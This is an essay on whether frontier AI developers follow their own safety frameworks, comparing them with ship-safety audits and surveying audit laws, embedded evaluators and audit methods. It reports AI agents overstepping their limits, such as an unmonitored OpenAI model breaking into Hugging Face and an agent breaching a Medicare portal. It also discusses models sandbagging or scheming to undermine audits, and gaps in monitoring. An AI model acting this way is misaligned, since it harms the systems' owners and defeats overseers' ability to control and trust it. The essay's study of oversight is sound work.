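In the summer of 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

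That explanation suggests that the rule was too weak. The framework's strictest duties begin when OpenAI decides that a model has reached, or might have reached, a threshold. If staff underestimate the model, they can follow the framework and still leave the model unmonitored. Staff may have breached internal procedures that required monitoring anyway, but OpenAI's public account describes a misjudgement.

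OpenAI's response was expensive. It made new monitoring compulsory when it trains its more capable models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The monitoring checks every token, a small piece of text, and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. An organisation interested only in its records would have found a cheaper remedy, although OpenAI also had its reputation and customers to consider after a public break-in.

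OpenAI's disclosures have been uneven. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the Australian government heard about it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

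A company that keeps its records clean for show would be unlikely to publish 19 embarrassing cases. But in the Medicare case, three months was a long time for a government not to know that someone else's software had been inside its systems. Voluntary disclosure can show that an incident happened, but it lets the company choose when the people affected find out. The Medicare delay would be an open breach only if OpenAI had promised faster notice.

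A dispute about staffing is closer to an example of drift. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, its preparedness team, in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If a company kept its framework but took the people who carry it out off that work, its tests might become less thorough while its documents looked the same. If those people only changed managers, the tests might be as thorough as before. Comparing the work behind successive model reports could settle which happened, but an organisation chart or a denial cannot.

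### When a framework changed what a company did

Safety frameworks have also led companies to do things that cost them time or money. In an early example, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, although it had not confirmed this.

OpenAI did something similar with its Astra model in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity ability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. A Critical model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter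 security requirements, and slowed development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

This is the best evidence that a framework changed a decision, because the text required safeguards during development and OpenAI slowed development to provide them. The announcement also came within a day of the conclusion. OpenAI might have slowed down without any framework, since it was under pressure after the Hugging Face break-in only weeks earlier. Still, the Critical threshold gave staff who wanted to slow down a written rule to cite, and some Norwegian safety managers valued the ISM Code for the same reason.

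On 30 September Google released Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, only to a restricted group, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's framework requires adequate safeguards before it externally releases a model that has reached a dangerous level for misuse, so the restriction is at least consistent with the framework. The safety report that followed includes sections on independent external testing and on whether the model deliberately underperformed in tests. A company treating its framework as paperwork could have left out the second topic, since it raises doubt about every other result.

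Anthropic went further at the end of November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy ahead of its stock market listing, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

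In the February rewrite, Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause, but nine months later it paused releases anyway. Version 3.1 had stated that the company remained free to do so. Anthropic may therefore be acting more cautiously than its policy requires, a possibility that people who worry about paperwork seldom consider. But it can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and the announcement concerned general release, while the original promise also covered development.

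Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and that embedded evaluators have begun work there. He has an obvious interest in describing the company this way. Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic has not released particular models, but they can't tell how much revenue it lost or what it would have released otherwise.

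Smaller promises with dates are easier to follow. In February 2026 Anthropic aimed to develop, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways round a model's filters) that would at least match the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with payment programmes that ran from April to September. Anthropic graded its own work, and a goal met that early may have been too easy, although the company had expressed only moderate confidence when setting it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports the next dated promise, a policy framework on the speed of AI development, and anyone will be able to see whether it arrives on time.

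### Why the known cases say little about drift

Most of the known cases are changes to a framework's text, missing reports or incidents that a company disclosed. This probably reflects what outsiders can see more than what goes wrong most often. Suppose that in one year developers relax ten rules, publish ten reports late and let ten internal procedures slip. Outsiders might notice all ten rule changes, nine of the late reports and one of the slipped procedures. Slipped procedures would then make up one of the 20 known cases, or 5%, although they were a third of the total.

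Some of the missing evidence probably exists inside the companies. Anthropic lets staff report suspected violations of its policy anonymously and updates its board every quarter. If a report is correct and involves a serious safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board, but it only "may" tell the public. Anthropic also promises either to follow the practices described in its Risk Reports or to report noteworthy deviations, generally in the next Risk Report. This commitment is the one aimed most directly at drift, but it depends on the people who must report a deviation noticing it and considering it noteworthy.

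Frequent rewriting also makes it harder to compare practice with policy over time. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy in the first 29 months and then five in the 134 days from 24 February to 8 July 2026. If a shipping company has used the same tank-entry procedure for ten years, an auditor can compare practice at the beginning and the end with the same standard. When the standard changes every few weeks, practice has little time to drift from any one version, and a researcher who finds a difference between two years can't easily tell whether people stopped following a rule or the company changed it.

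Vaguer wording can also make drift harder to prove. Anthropic's first policy set the effort that testers should put into bringing out a model's abilities at 1% of computing power. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the figure with a requirement to match the effort expected of potential adversaries. In its 2026 policy, it promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk. Under the first policy, an auditor who saw from the computer logs that testers had cut their effort from 1% to 0.1% could have recorded a non-conformity. Today the auditor would have to argue about what counts as significant.

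## Who audits AI developers, and on what terms

No American law yet requires AI developers to have their safety frameworks audited. The first compulsory audits are due in Illinois in 2028, about five years after the first frameworks appeared. Until then, outside checking depends on voluntary pledges and contracts that developers negotiate with their evaluators. Shipping companies choose and pay their certification auditors, and AI developers will choose their own under almost every arrangement now planned. The arrangements differ more in what the auditor may see, who may publish the result, and what happens if it is bad.

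### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Neither law requires an audit, as the law firm Cooley points out. Officials will therefore learn of most breaches from the developer's own reports, which is also how critics found out what OpenAI had left out for GPT-5.3-Codex. Otherwise they will need whistleblowers, who are protected under California's law but not New York's.

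Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. From 2028, a company that develops the most advanced models and has annual revenue above $500 million must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. Those rules require the company to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to examine the company's conduct as well as its documents. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority.

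The Illinois law covers the auditor's independence and experience, and gives the auditor access to all necessary materials, subject to the developer's security and confidentiality rules. This access is valuable, but ISM auditors usually had too little time to use theirs. The Illinois audits could fail in the same way if developers hire the firm that promises to finish fastest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law firm Cooley writes that the developer must provide "the audit report" to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. Another law firm, DLA Piper, specifies that this is the redacted version, and finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full one. If DLA Piper is right, the developer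 chooses which findings its enforcer can read. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so a court could presumably obtain it, but someone would first need a reason to sue.

The auditor has to judge whether the developer has "substantially complied", which leaves room for interpretation. Of the four lapses from 2024 that Anthropic has admitted, an auditor would surely forgive a round of tests that finished three days late, but leaving out basic test techniques is harder to excuse. ISM auditors face a similar choice when they grade a non-conformity as minor or major, and the recognised organisations' very different results suggest that audit firms could apply quite different standards.

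Illinois can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeats. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers. That is probably less than the company would lose by holding back an important model for a month, so the published report may matter more than the fine, at least if customers and investors read it.

Cooley advises developers to start building "audit-ready governance structures" now, keep consistent records of tests and risk assessments, and review how legal privilege applies to audits. Good records would also help an honest auditor, but shipping companies too began by making sure they had something to show, and their manuals then grew longer. Cooley lists as a legal risk that an audit report may expose gaps between documented policies and actual practices, though exposing those gaps is the main reason to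 have an audit.

### The federal bill

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (bill text of 22 July 2026) would create two kinds of outside check. One is an annual compliance audit, much like Illinois's, for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor would assess whether the company had substantially complied with its framework, and would have to describe and explain any material deviation.

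Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. This rules out the most direct financial pressure, but a developer could still pay the full fee for a critical report and hire a different auditor the following year, which is the pressure that people in shipping describe. The auditor would be entitled to see unredacted documents, access systems and interview staff. The developer could still forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises.

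The other check would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a body licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are adequate, as well as whether the company follows them. If a developer raised a threshold just before its new model crossed it, an IVO could therefore report that the new rule was too weak, even though a compliance auditor would find that staff had obeyed it.

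Suppose an IVO finds that a company's filters no longer stop people from getting dangerous laboratory advice. The process would go as follows.

1. The IVO sends its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. It must report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information overturns an earlier favourable finding.
2. After a regular report, the company has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about the filters.
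3. The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the department its response with the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.
5. If the IVO decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

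This is much stronger than ISM certification in several respects. The government gets the report at the same time as the company, and may read the unredacted version and its supporting material. The Secretary's emergency order would resemble a port's power to detain a ship. The department could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding, as the second team in Gujarat did when it repeated auditors' measurements. But the bill does not make these repeat assessments routine or require a different IVO to carry them out.

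The developer would still choose its IVO, and presumably pay it. To discourage leniency, the department could revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The IVO would keep its licence if it could show that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This gives an IVO good reason to be strict. For much the same reason that managers ashore add lines to checklists, it may also recommend everything it can think of, since there is no penalty for superfluous recommendations and omitting a necessary one could put it out of business.

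Lawsuits would add little pressure. An IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

Developers could be fined up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, so a violation that lasted 30 days could cost $30 million. Because the fine grows each day, it gives the company a reason to correct the fault quickly, as detaining a ship does.

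Three of the bill's provisions look weak or unfinished. The bill defines acceptable protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent IVOs could easily disagree about that. A company that makes a significant change to its framework would have to publish a justification within 30 days, but Anthropic already explains its changes, and this has not prevented it from weakening its policy. The bill is also unclear about whether officials see compliance audits in full. One provision gives them a redacted copy, while another requires the developer to send the department an unredacted copy of anything it redacts.

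The bill defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, and it lets the department raise that figure but not lower it. If developers later learn to build equally capable models with less computing than that, the law would not cover those models, and only Congress could extend it to them.

### Europe's Code of Practice

In July 2025, the European Union published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to write a safety framework and to have independent outside evaluators assess their most capable models. They can skip the outside evaluation if a model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception is understandable while there are few qualified evaluators,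 but it gives companies a reason not to search hard for one.

Under the Code, developers choose their own evaluators, but the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself and require the company to restrict or withdraw it. This power resembles port State control more closely than anything in the American state laws, because the Commission answers to neither the developer nor its home government and doesn't have to wait for the developer's evaluator to find a problem.

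### An auditor by New Year's Eve

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed what the White House calls its accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026) reports that each company is to set up its own safety controls and have them reviewed by both its staff and independent outsiders. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and also covers oversight by company boards.

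It originally contained no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the six companies accepted some dates in early December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

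The auditors will start a month before the companies have to settle the standards, which is a strange order. An auditor could use that month to learn how the company works. But a company could also keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, since there is no deadline for finishing the audit. There is also no penalty for missing the dates (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). By contrast, a shipping company that fails its audit loses the certificate it needs to operate.

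The dates are still useful because anyone will be able to see whether six companies have announced an auditor by 1 January. A company that has not will have to explain itself to an administration that can put pressure on it in other ways. Meeting the deadline will not show whether the audits are any good. Anthropic has described the pledge as a commitment to work with external "auditors or evaluators", so it may be able to meet the December deadline with contracts it already has.

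### Outsiders with a desk

Those contracts came from a pledge Amodei made in September 2026. He promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could report incidents and verify that Anthropic follows its safety practices and commitments. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

The best-known of these embedded evaluators come from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, the website that OpenAI's model broke into.

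EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given the six evaluators company equipment and space in its offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

Accenture's position is more awkward. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better but says that neither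 exists yet.

Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that losing this contract might do it little harm. But with its staff using Claude Code on that scale, it has some operational dependence on Anthropic, and a public quarrel would be inconvenient for both companies. Classification societies that also audit a ship's safety management are in a similar position. Under the House bill, an applicant for an IVO licence would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, which Accenture might struggle to do.

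METR is funded by donations, so it doesn't depend on fees from the companies it assesses. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no fee for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. However, METR can't do this work unless a company gives it access. It may lose that access if it is too strict, just as a recognised organisation in shipping may lose a customer.

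METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had shaped the process. The companies could redact the report, and they also had a "silent exit option", which presumably meant that a company could withdraw without METR telling anyone. Such an option can make published results look better than they should. If ten companies joined an exercise and the three with serious problems left quietly, the public would read seven reassuring assessments without knowing that three companies had withdrawn.

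Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to decline the audit.

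The objection about authority seems to me the strongest of the three, because better-chosen staff or more money would not answer it. Gyges is also right that bank supervisors are a poor comparison, since a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. But an evaluator can be useful without the power to compel anything. Oil companies' inspectors can't detain a tanker, yet their reports matter because others act on them. Much of METR's usefulness therefore depends on what it may publish.

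### Terms of access and what the public got

Three of METR's published engagements with Anthropic in 2026 ran on different terms.

| Engagement | What METR saw | Control over publication | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot with four companies, February to March | The most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning | Companies could redact or leave | Except where the report noted it, no further redaction mattered to the conclusions |
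| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report | Only the internal version of the Risk Report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part | No redactions, and minor changes after feedback |
| Assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, August to October | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

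The misalignment review had the harshest terms and no redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work relatively lightweight, and reviewers who read a single document have less confidential information to reveal. The last assessment produced far more information that Anthropic wanted to keep private. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, whereas an ISM auditor may have an afternoon.

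According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors. The concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research could help its rivals do the same. But the redactions leave readers with little means of checking METR's conclusions. METR's right to disclose that material was redacted helps, because readers at least know that the evidence exists and that somebody outside the company has seen it.

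### A factor of two

The same access let METR compare Anthropic's public account with its private one. Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August Risk Report that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company conceded that the true figure could plausibly be above two.

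The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of progress, and METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

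METR's own measurement could not settle the matter either. Using Anthropic's version of a general capability index, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models gave 1.4, and other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A threshold of about two falls in the middle of that range, so a company that would rather not cross it can report a figure just below two without falsifying anything.

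Anthropic expressed more confidence in its published report than in its private one, which suited the company. Readers of the public version could not have discovered the difference, and an evaluator subject to a veto might not have been able to disclose it. This was not paperwork compliance, because Anthropic recorded the doubt internally. It is also not evidence of drift, which would require the same comparison at two dates.

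At OpenAI, too, deep access exposed problems that documents had not shown. METR reported in October 2026 that the company's internal monitoring of its AI agents had gaps, and OpenAI has since widened the monitoring's coverage.

OpenAI's response is encouraging, but the company was free to ignore the finding, just as Anthropic was free to ignore METR's view of its threshold. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models later in November, but the timing alone doesn't show that METR influenced the decision.

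These assessments also mainly covered risk, the pace of progress and the quality of safeguards. Auditing whether staff follow the framework from one model to the next would be a different exercise, although Anthropic says embedded evaluators can verify its commitments. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Repeatable tests would be especially useful for detecting drift, because a later evaluator could rerun them.

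Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for auditors. She argues that companies do not yet make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor asked to certify that a model is safe would therefore have to rely on opaque judgement. This is a serious problem for the House bill's IVOs, who would have to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risks. It is less serious for a compliance auditor, who does not need a settled science of AI risk to check whether a committee met before a release or only signed the minutes afterwards.

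## What an audit of an AI developer would have to check

ISM auditors also had to find out whether people did what the minutes and checklists recorded, and they often couldn't tell. Auditors of AI developers could have the same problem if the conditions that caused it in shipping also exist at AI companies.

### How far the comparison holds

Several of those conditions exist. Developers write their own rules, so they have the same reason as shipping companies to document whatever an auditor might ask for. They also choose their auditors and work under commercial time pressure. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major new models come out about every 110 days. A six-week test would fill more than a third of that interval. A team running late has much the same reason to cut the test short as the ship's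 officer with 45 lines to complete before reaching the quay.

There are only a few leading AI developers, so auditors could study each one closely. In shipping, one recognised organisation alone carried out 18,800 ship audits in five years. But an auditor with few clients depends more on the fees from each. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that other professions typically see a threat to independence when one client supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor with six clients paying equal fees would get about 17% from each.

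AI researchers can also quit and speak out more easily than seafarers who depend on a manager for their next contract, but they still have reasons to keep quiet. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists fear of retaliation, confidentiality agreements and pay that rises with the company's value. An employee whose shares gain value with each release is in a similar position to the crew that hid a motorman's injury to protect everyone's bonus.

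Logs are probably the most useful difference between auditing an AI developer and auditing a ship. Computers record when a training job started, which machines it used and when somebody first ran the finished model. Engineers need these records to run the machines, so they exist even if no auditor asks for them, whereas most of a ship's checklists have no matching record.

Frameworks also change within months, so the auditor has to establish which version applied on which day. Developers may not announce every change, and *Silent Revision*, a 2026 paper, attempts to measure the unannounced ones.

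Most of these differences make a gap between documents and practice easier to find, but not less likely to occur. Only the frequent rewriting gives practice less time to drift from the documents, and it also gives developers more chances to weaken their policies.

### What is harder than on a ship

IMO's experts had 65 accident reports to learn from. AI developers have had far fewer serious accidents, and outsiders have investigated few of them in any depth. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that they had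 to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. With so little evidence from accidents, it is hard to know which procedures prevent harm, and therefore which missed steps an auditor should record as major non-conformities.

An auditor would also have no agreed standard of adequate safety to apply. A ship's crew can compare an air reading from a tank with an agreed safe level, but there is no agreed limit on how much help with a pathogen an AI model can safely give. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that assessors' results are difficult to compare because there are no technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities.

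Unlike a lifeboat engine, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, for example by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that AI systems were at least a few months away from very sophisticated scheming to undermine an audit, and those few months have now passed.

A developer could also cheat by answering an auditor's query with the model's response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small models and trained detectors with varying access to each model's internal workings. Internal access was decisive in catching the swap. In an audit for unequal treatment of two groups, more queries and computing power helped more than internal access did. Results from small models may not carry over to the largest ones, but they suggest that an auditor who suspects deception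 needs access to the model's internal workings.

AI can write compliance documents with almost no effort. On one ship in IMO's study, the risk assessments were nearly identical for every job, which showed that they were a paper exercise. A language model could produce a different and plausible assessment for each job in minutes, along with the minutes of a meeting to discuss them. Length, detail and polish would then be weak evidence of how much thought anyone had given to the risk. AI can help auditors read these documents, but the text alone can't show whether the meeting took place. Auditors need evidence that is harder to invent, such as the computing time a test used.

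### Reviewing compliance from outside

Homewood and colleagues propose that an outside firm check whether a developer follows its own framework. They leave the framework's adequacy to a separate review, so this audit would not prevent the developer from weakening the framework.

The reviewer must first turn vague promises into things somebody can check. In one of the paper's examples, the objective is to keep a safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough, accurate after release. The company would support this objective with five controls, including two named people who monitor the safety case, a quarterly threat review and a meeting after each release. The reviewer would test a random selection of the controls.

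This would make a vague framework much easier to audit, but the company could hold the quarterly meeting and write good minutes without anyone reconsidering the safety case. Whether the reviewer would notice depends on the evidence, which Homewood and colleagues sort into four kinds:

- structural, such as organisation charts and board minutes
- procedural, such as internal reports and descriptions of processes
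- operational, such as staff interviews and watching people work
- technical, such as system logs and the reviewer's own tests

They warn that a reviewer who has only the structural kind may miss drift.

They then offer developers three packages. In the cheapest, an accounting firm reads structural documents at a time that suits the developer. The developer announces that a review took place, but doesn't have to delay anything, whatever the reviewer finds. This package would reproduce most of what went wrong in shipping. It is also weaker than ISM certification, where the auditor at least boards the ship and the shipping company can lose its certificate.

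The fullest package uses all four kinds of evidence every year, adds specialists to the accounting firm, and has the company delay certain actions until it complies in key areas. An auditor with that evidence could have caught the officer who ticked 45 boxes after mooring. Homewood and colleagues consider only the cheapest package and a middle one feasible for a first review. The middle one adds procedural documents and staff interviews, so it might reveal a skipped test if somebody mentioned it.

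Annual reviews also encourage staff to change their habits while they expect the reviewer, which the paper calls "review-time behavior". Tying reviews to major releases could make this useful, because staff would then be most careful when the risk is greatest. But the reviewer would still learn little about the rest of the year, as Princess Cruises' advance teams show.

### Four levels of assurance

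Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on how much confidence an audit can justify. An audit report would state which level the auditor had reached. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, as they acknowledge.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could catch | What the auditor would miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Typically a few weeks, with use of the model, some documents and key staff | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
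| AAL-2 | Months, with partial access to models' internals, samples of logs, decision records and interviews | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results in the areas sampled | Undisclosed models and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years, with full access to models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
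| AAL-4 | Continuous access, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Tricks that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. According to the paper, an AAL-1 auditor would miss gaps between documents and practice. Such gaps were the main failure in shipping. AAL-2 is therefore the lowest level useful for finding them, and even then the auditor has to sample the right area. In January 2026 the researchers expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026, and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

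Their warning about what they call portfolio blindness applies at any level. An auditor may examine a company's best-known model, find it well controlled, and overlook a riskier one that only staff use. A ship auditor would make the same mistake by judging a fleet by the ship the company has just repaired.

They also want certificates to lapse when something important changes, such as the model or its safeguards. This would be a large improvement on an ISM certificate, which can last five years. But people would have to agree on which changes count, because a company could otherwise call every change minor, and they concede that nobody has agreed on this.

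Two further proposals address lenient auditors. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would pay for the audit. A public body would also supervise the auditors, and could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Repeat audits would have helped explain why the recognised organisations' results differed so widely.

### Auditors inside the company

An internal audit department stays at the developer, while outside auditors only visit. Gomez and colleagues describe a department led by a chief audit executive who reports to the board, and so does not depend on the managers whose work the department examines. The department would check the model (whether the dangerous-capability tests work), the systems around it (who can access the model, and whether monitoring raises an alarm) and governance (who can stop a release, and whether they ever do).

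Governance is the cheapest of these to audit, and the findings stay current longest, but they may not reflect the actual state of a company's systems. The paper's example is Equifax, a credit reporting company. In 2017 it had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but attackers exploited known software vulnerabilities that it had not fixed.

The department would therefore need to see how people work, as documents alone would not be enough. Gomez and colleagues call operational evidence, such as interviews and incident records, "the only way" to detect that documents and behaviour have diverged. This is slightly too strong, since a log can show that a test was skipped without an interview.

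Some of the suggested checks would work well against paperwork compliance. An auditor would look for cases where the framework stopped or changed a decision, and for releases that went ahead despite unresolved objections. If a committee reviewed 30 releases and changed nothing, the auditor should ask its members what they remember of the last three, though all 30 may have been fine. The auditor would also compare the cryptographic fingerprint of the tested model (a short code that changes if the model does) with that of the released one. A mismatch would show that the company had tested a different version from the one it released.

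Internal audits in shipping had a poor reputation even though the designated person had access to top management. A reporting line to the board is clearly not enough if nobody wants the findings. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), an earlier proposal, acknowledges that senior management can capture the internal audit department. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent internal head who brings in outside specialists. That would solve the shortage of time and familiarity that hampers outside auditors, but it would not help much if the board did not want to hear about problems.

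### One commitment, two audits

Suppose a developer's framework commits it to "test every model above the threshold before internal use". The company keeps a register of these models, with a test report for each.

In a document audit, the auditor asks for the register, which lists 31 models. All 31 reports are complete, clearly written and signed, so the auditor records full compliance.

In a practice audit, the auditor leaves the register until last.

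1. The auditor and the company agree on definitions before anyone counts. A model is above the threshold if it, or the model it was built from, took more than a set amount of computing to train. Internal use begins when anyone outside the training team, or any automated agent, first runs it.
2. The auditor searches the computing logs for every training run that passed the set amount.
3. The auditor searches the deployment logs for every model that staff or agents ran, with the date of first use. This finds modified versions of large models, which take too little computing to stand out in the first search.
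4. The auditor matches the two lists by fingerprint, so that a model with two names counts once. This leaves 40 qualifying models in internal use.
5. The auditor opens the register and compares.

The register contains 31 of the 40 models, so coverage is 77.5%, regardless of the quality of their reports. The first auditor could not have discovered the other nine models by studying those reports, because those nine have no reports.

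The second auditor could have saved time by sampling. Picking ten of the 40 models at random and asking for their test reports would give about a 95% chance of including at least one of the nine untested models. Sampling from the register would never turn one up, however many reports the auditor read, because none of the nine are on it.

The commitment also requires the company to finish each test before staff start using the model. If the company finished four of the 31 tests late, it met the commitment in 27 of the 40 cases, or 67.5%.

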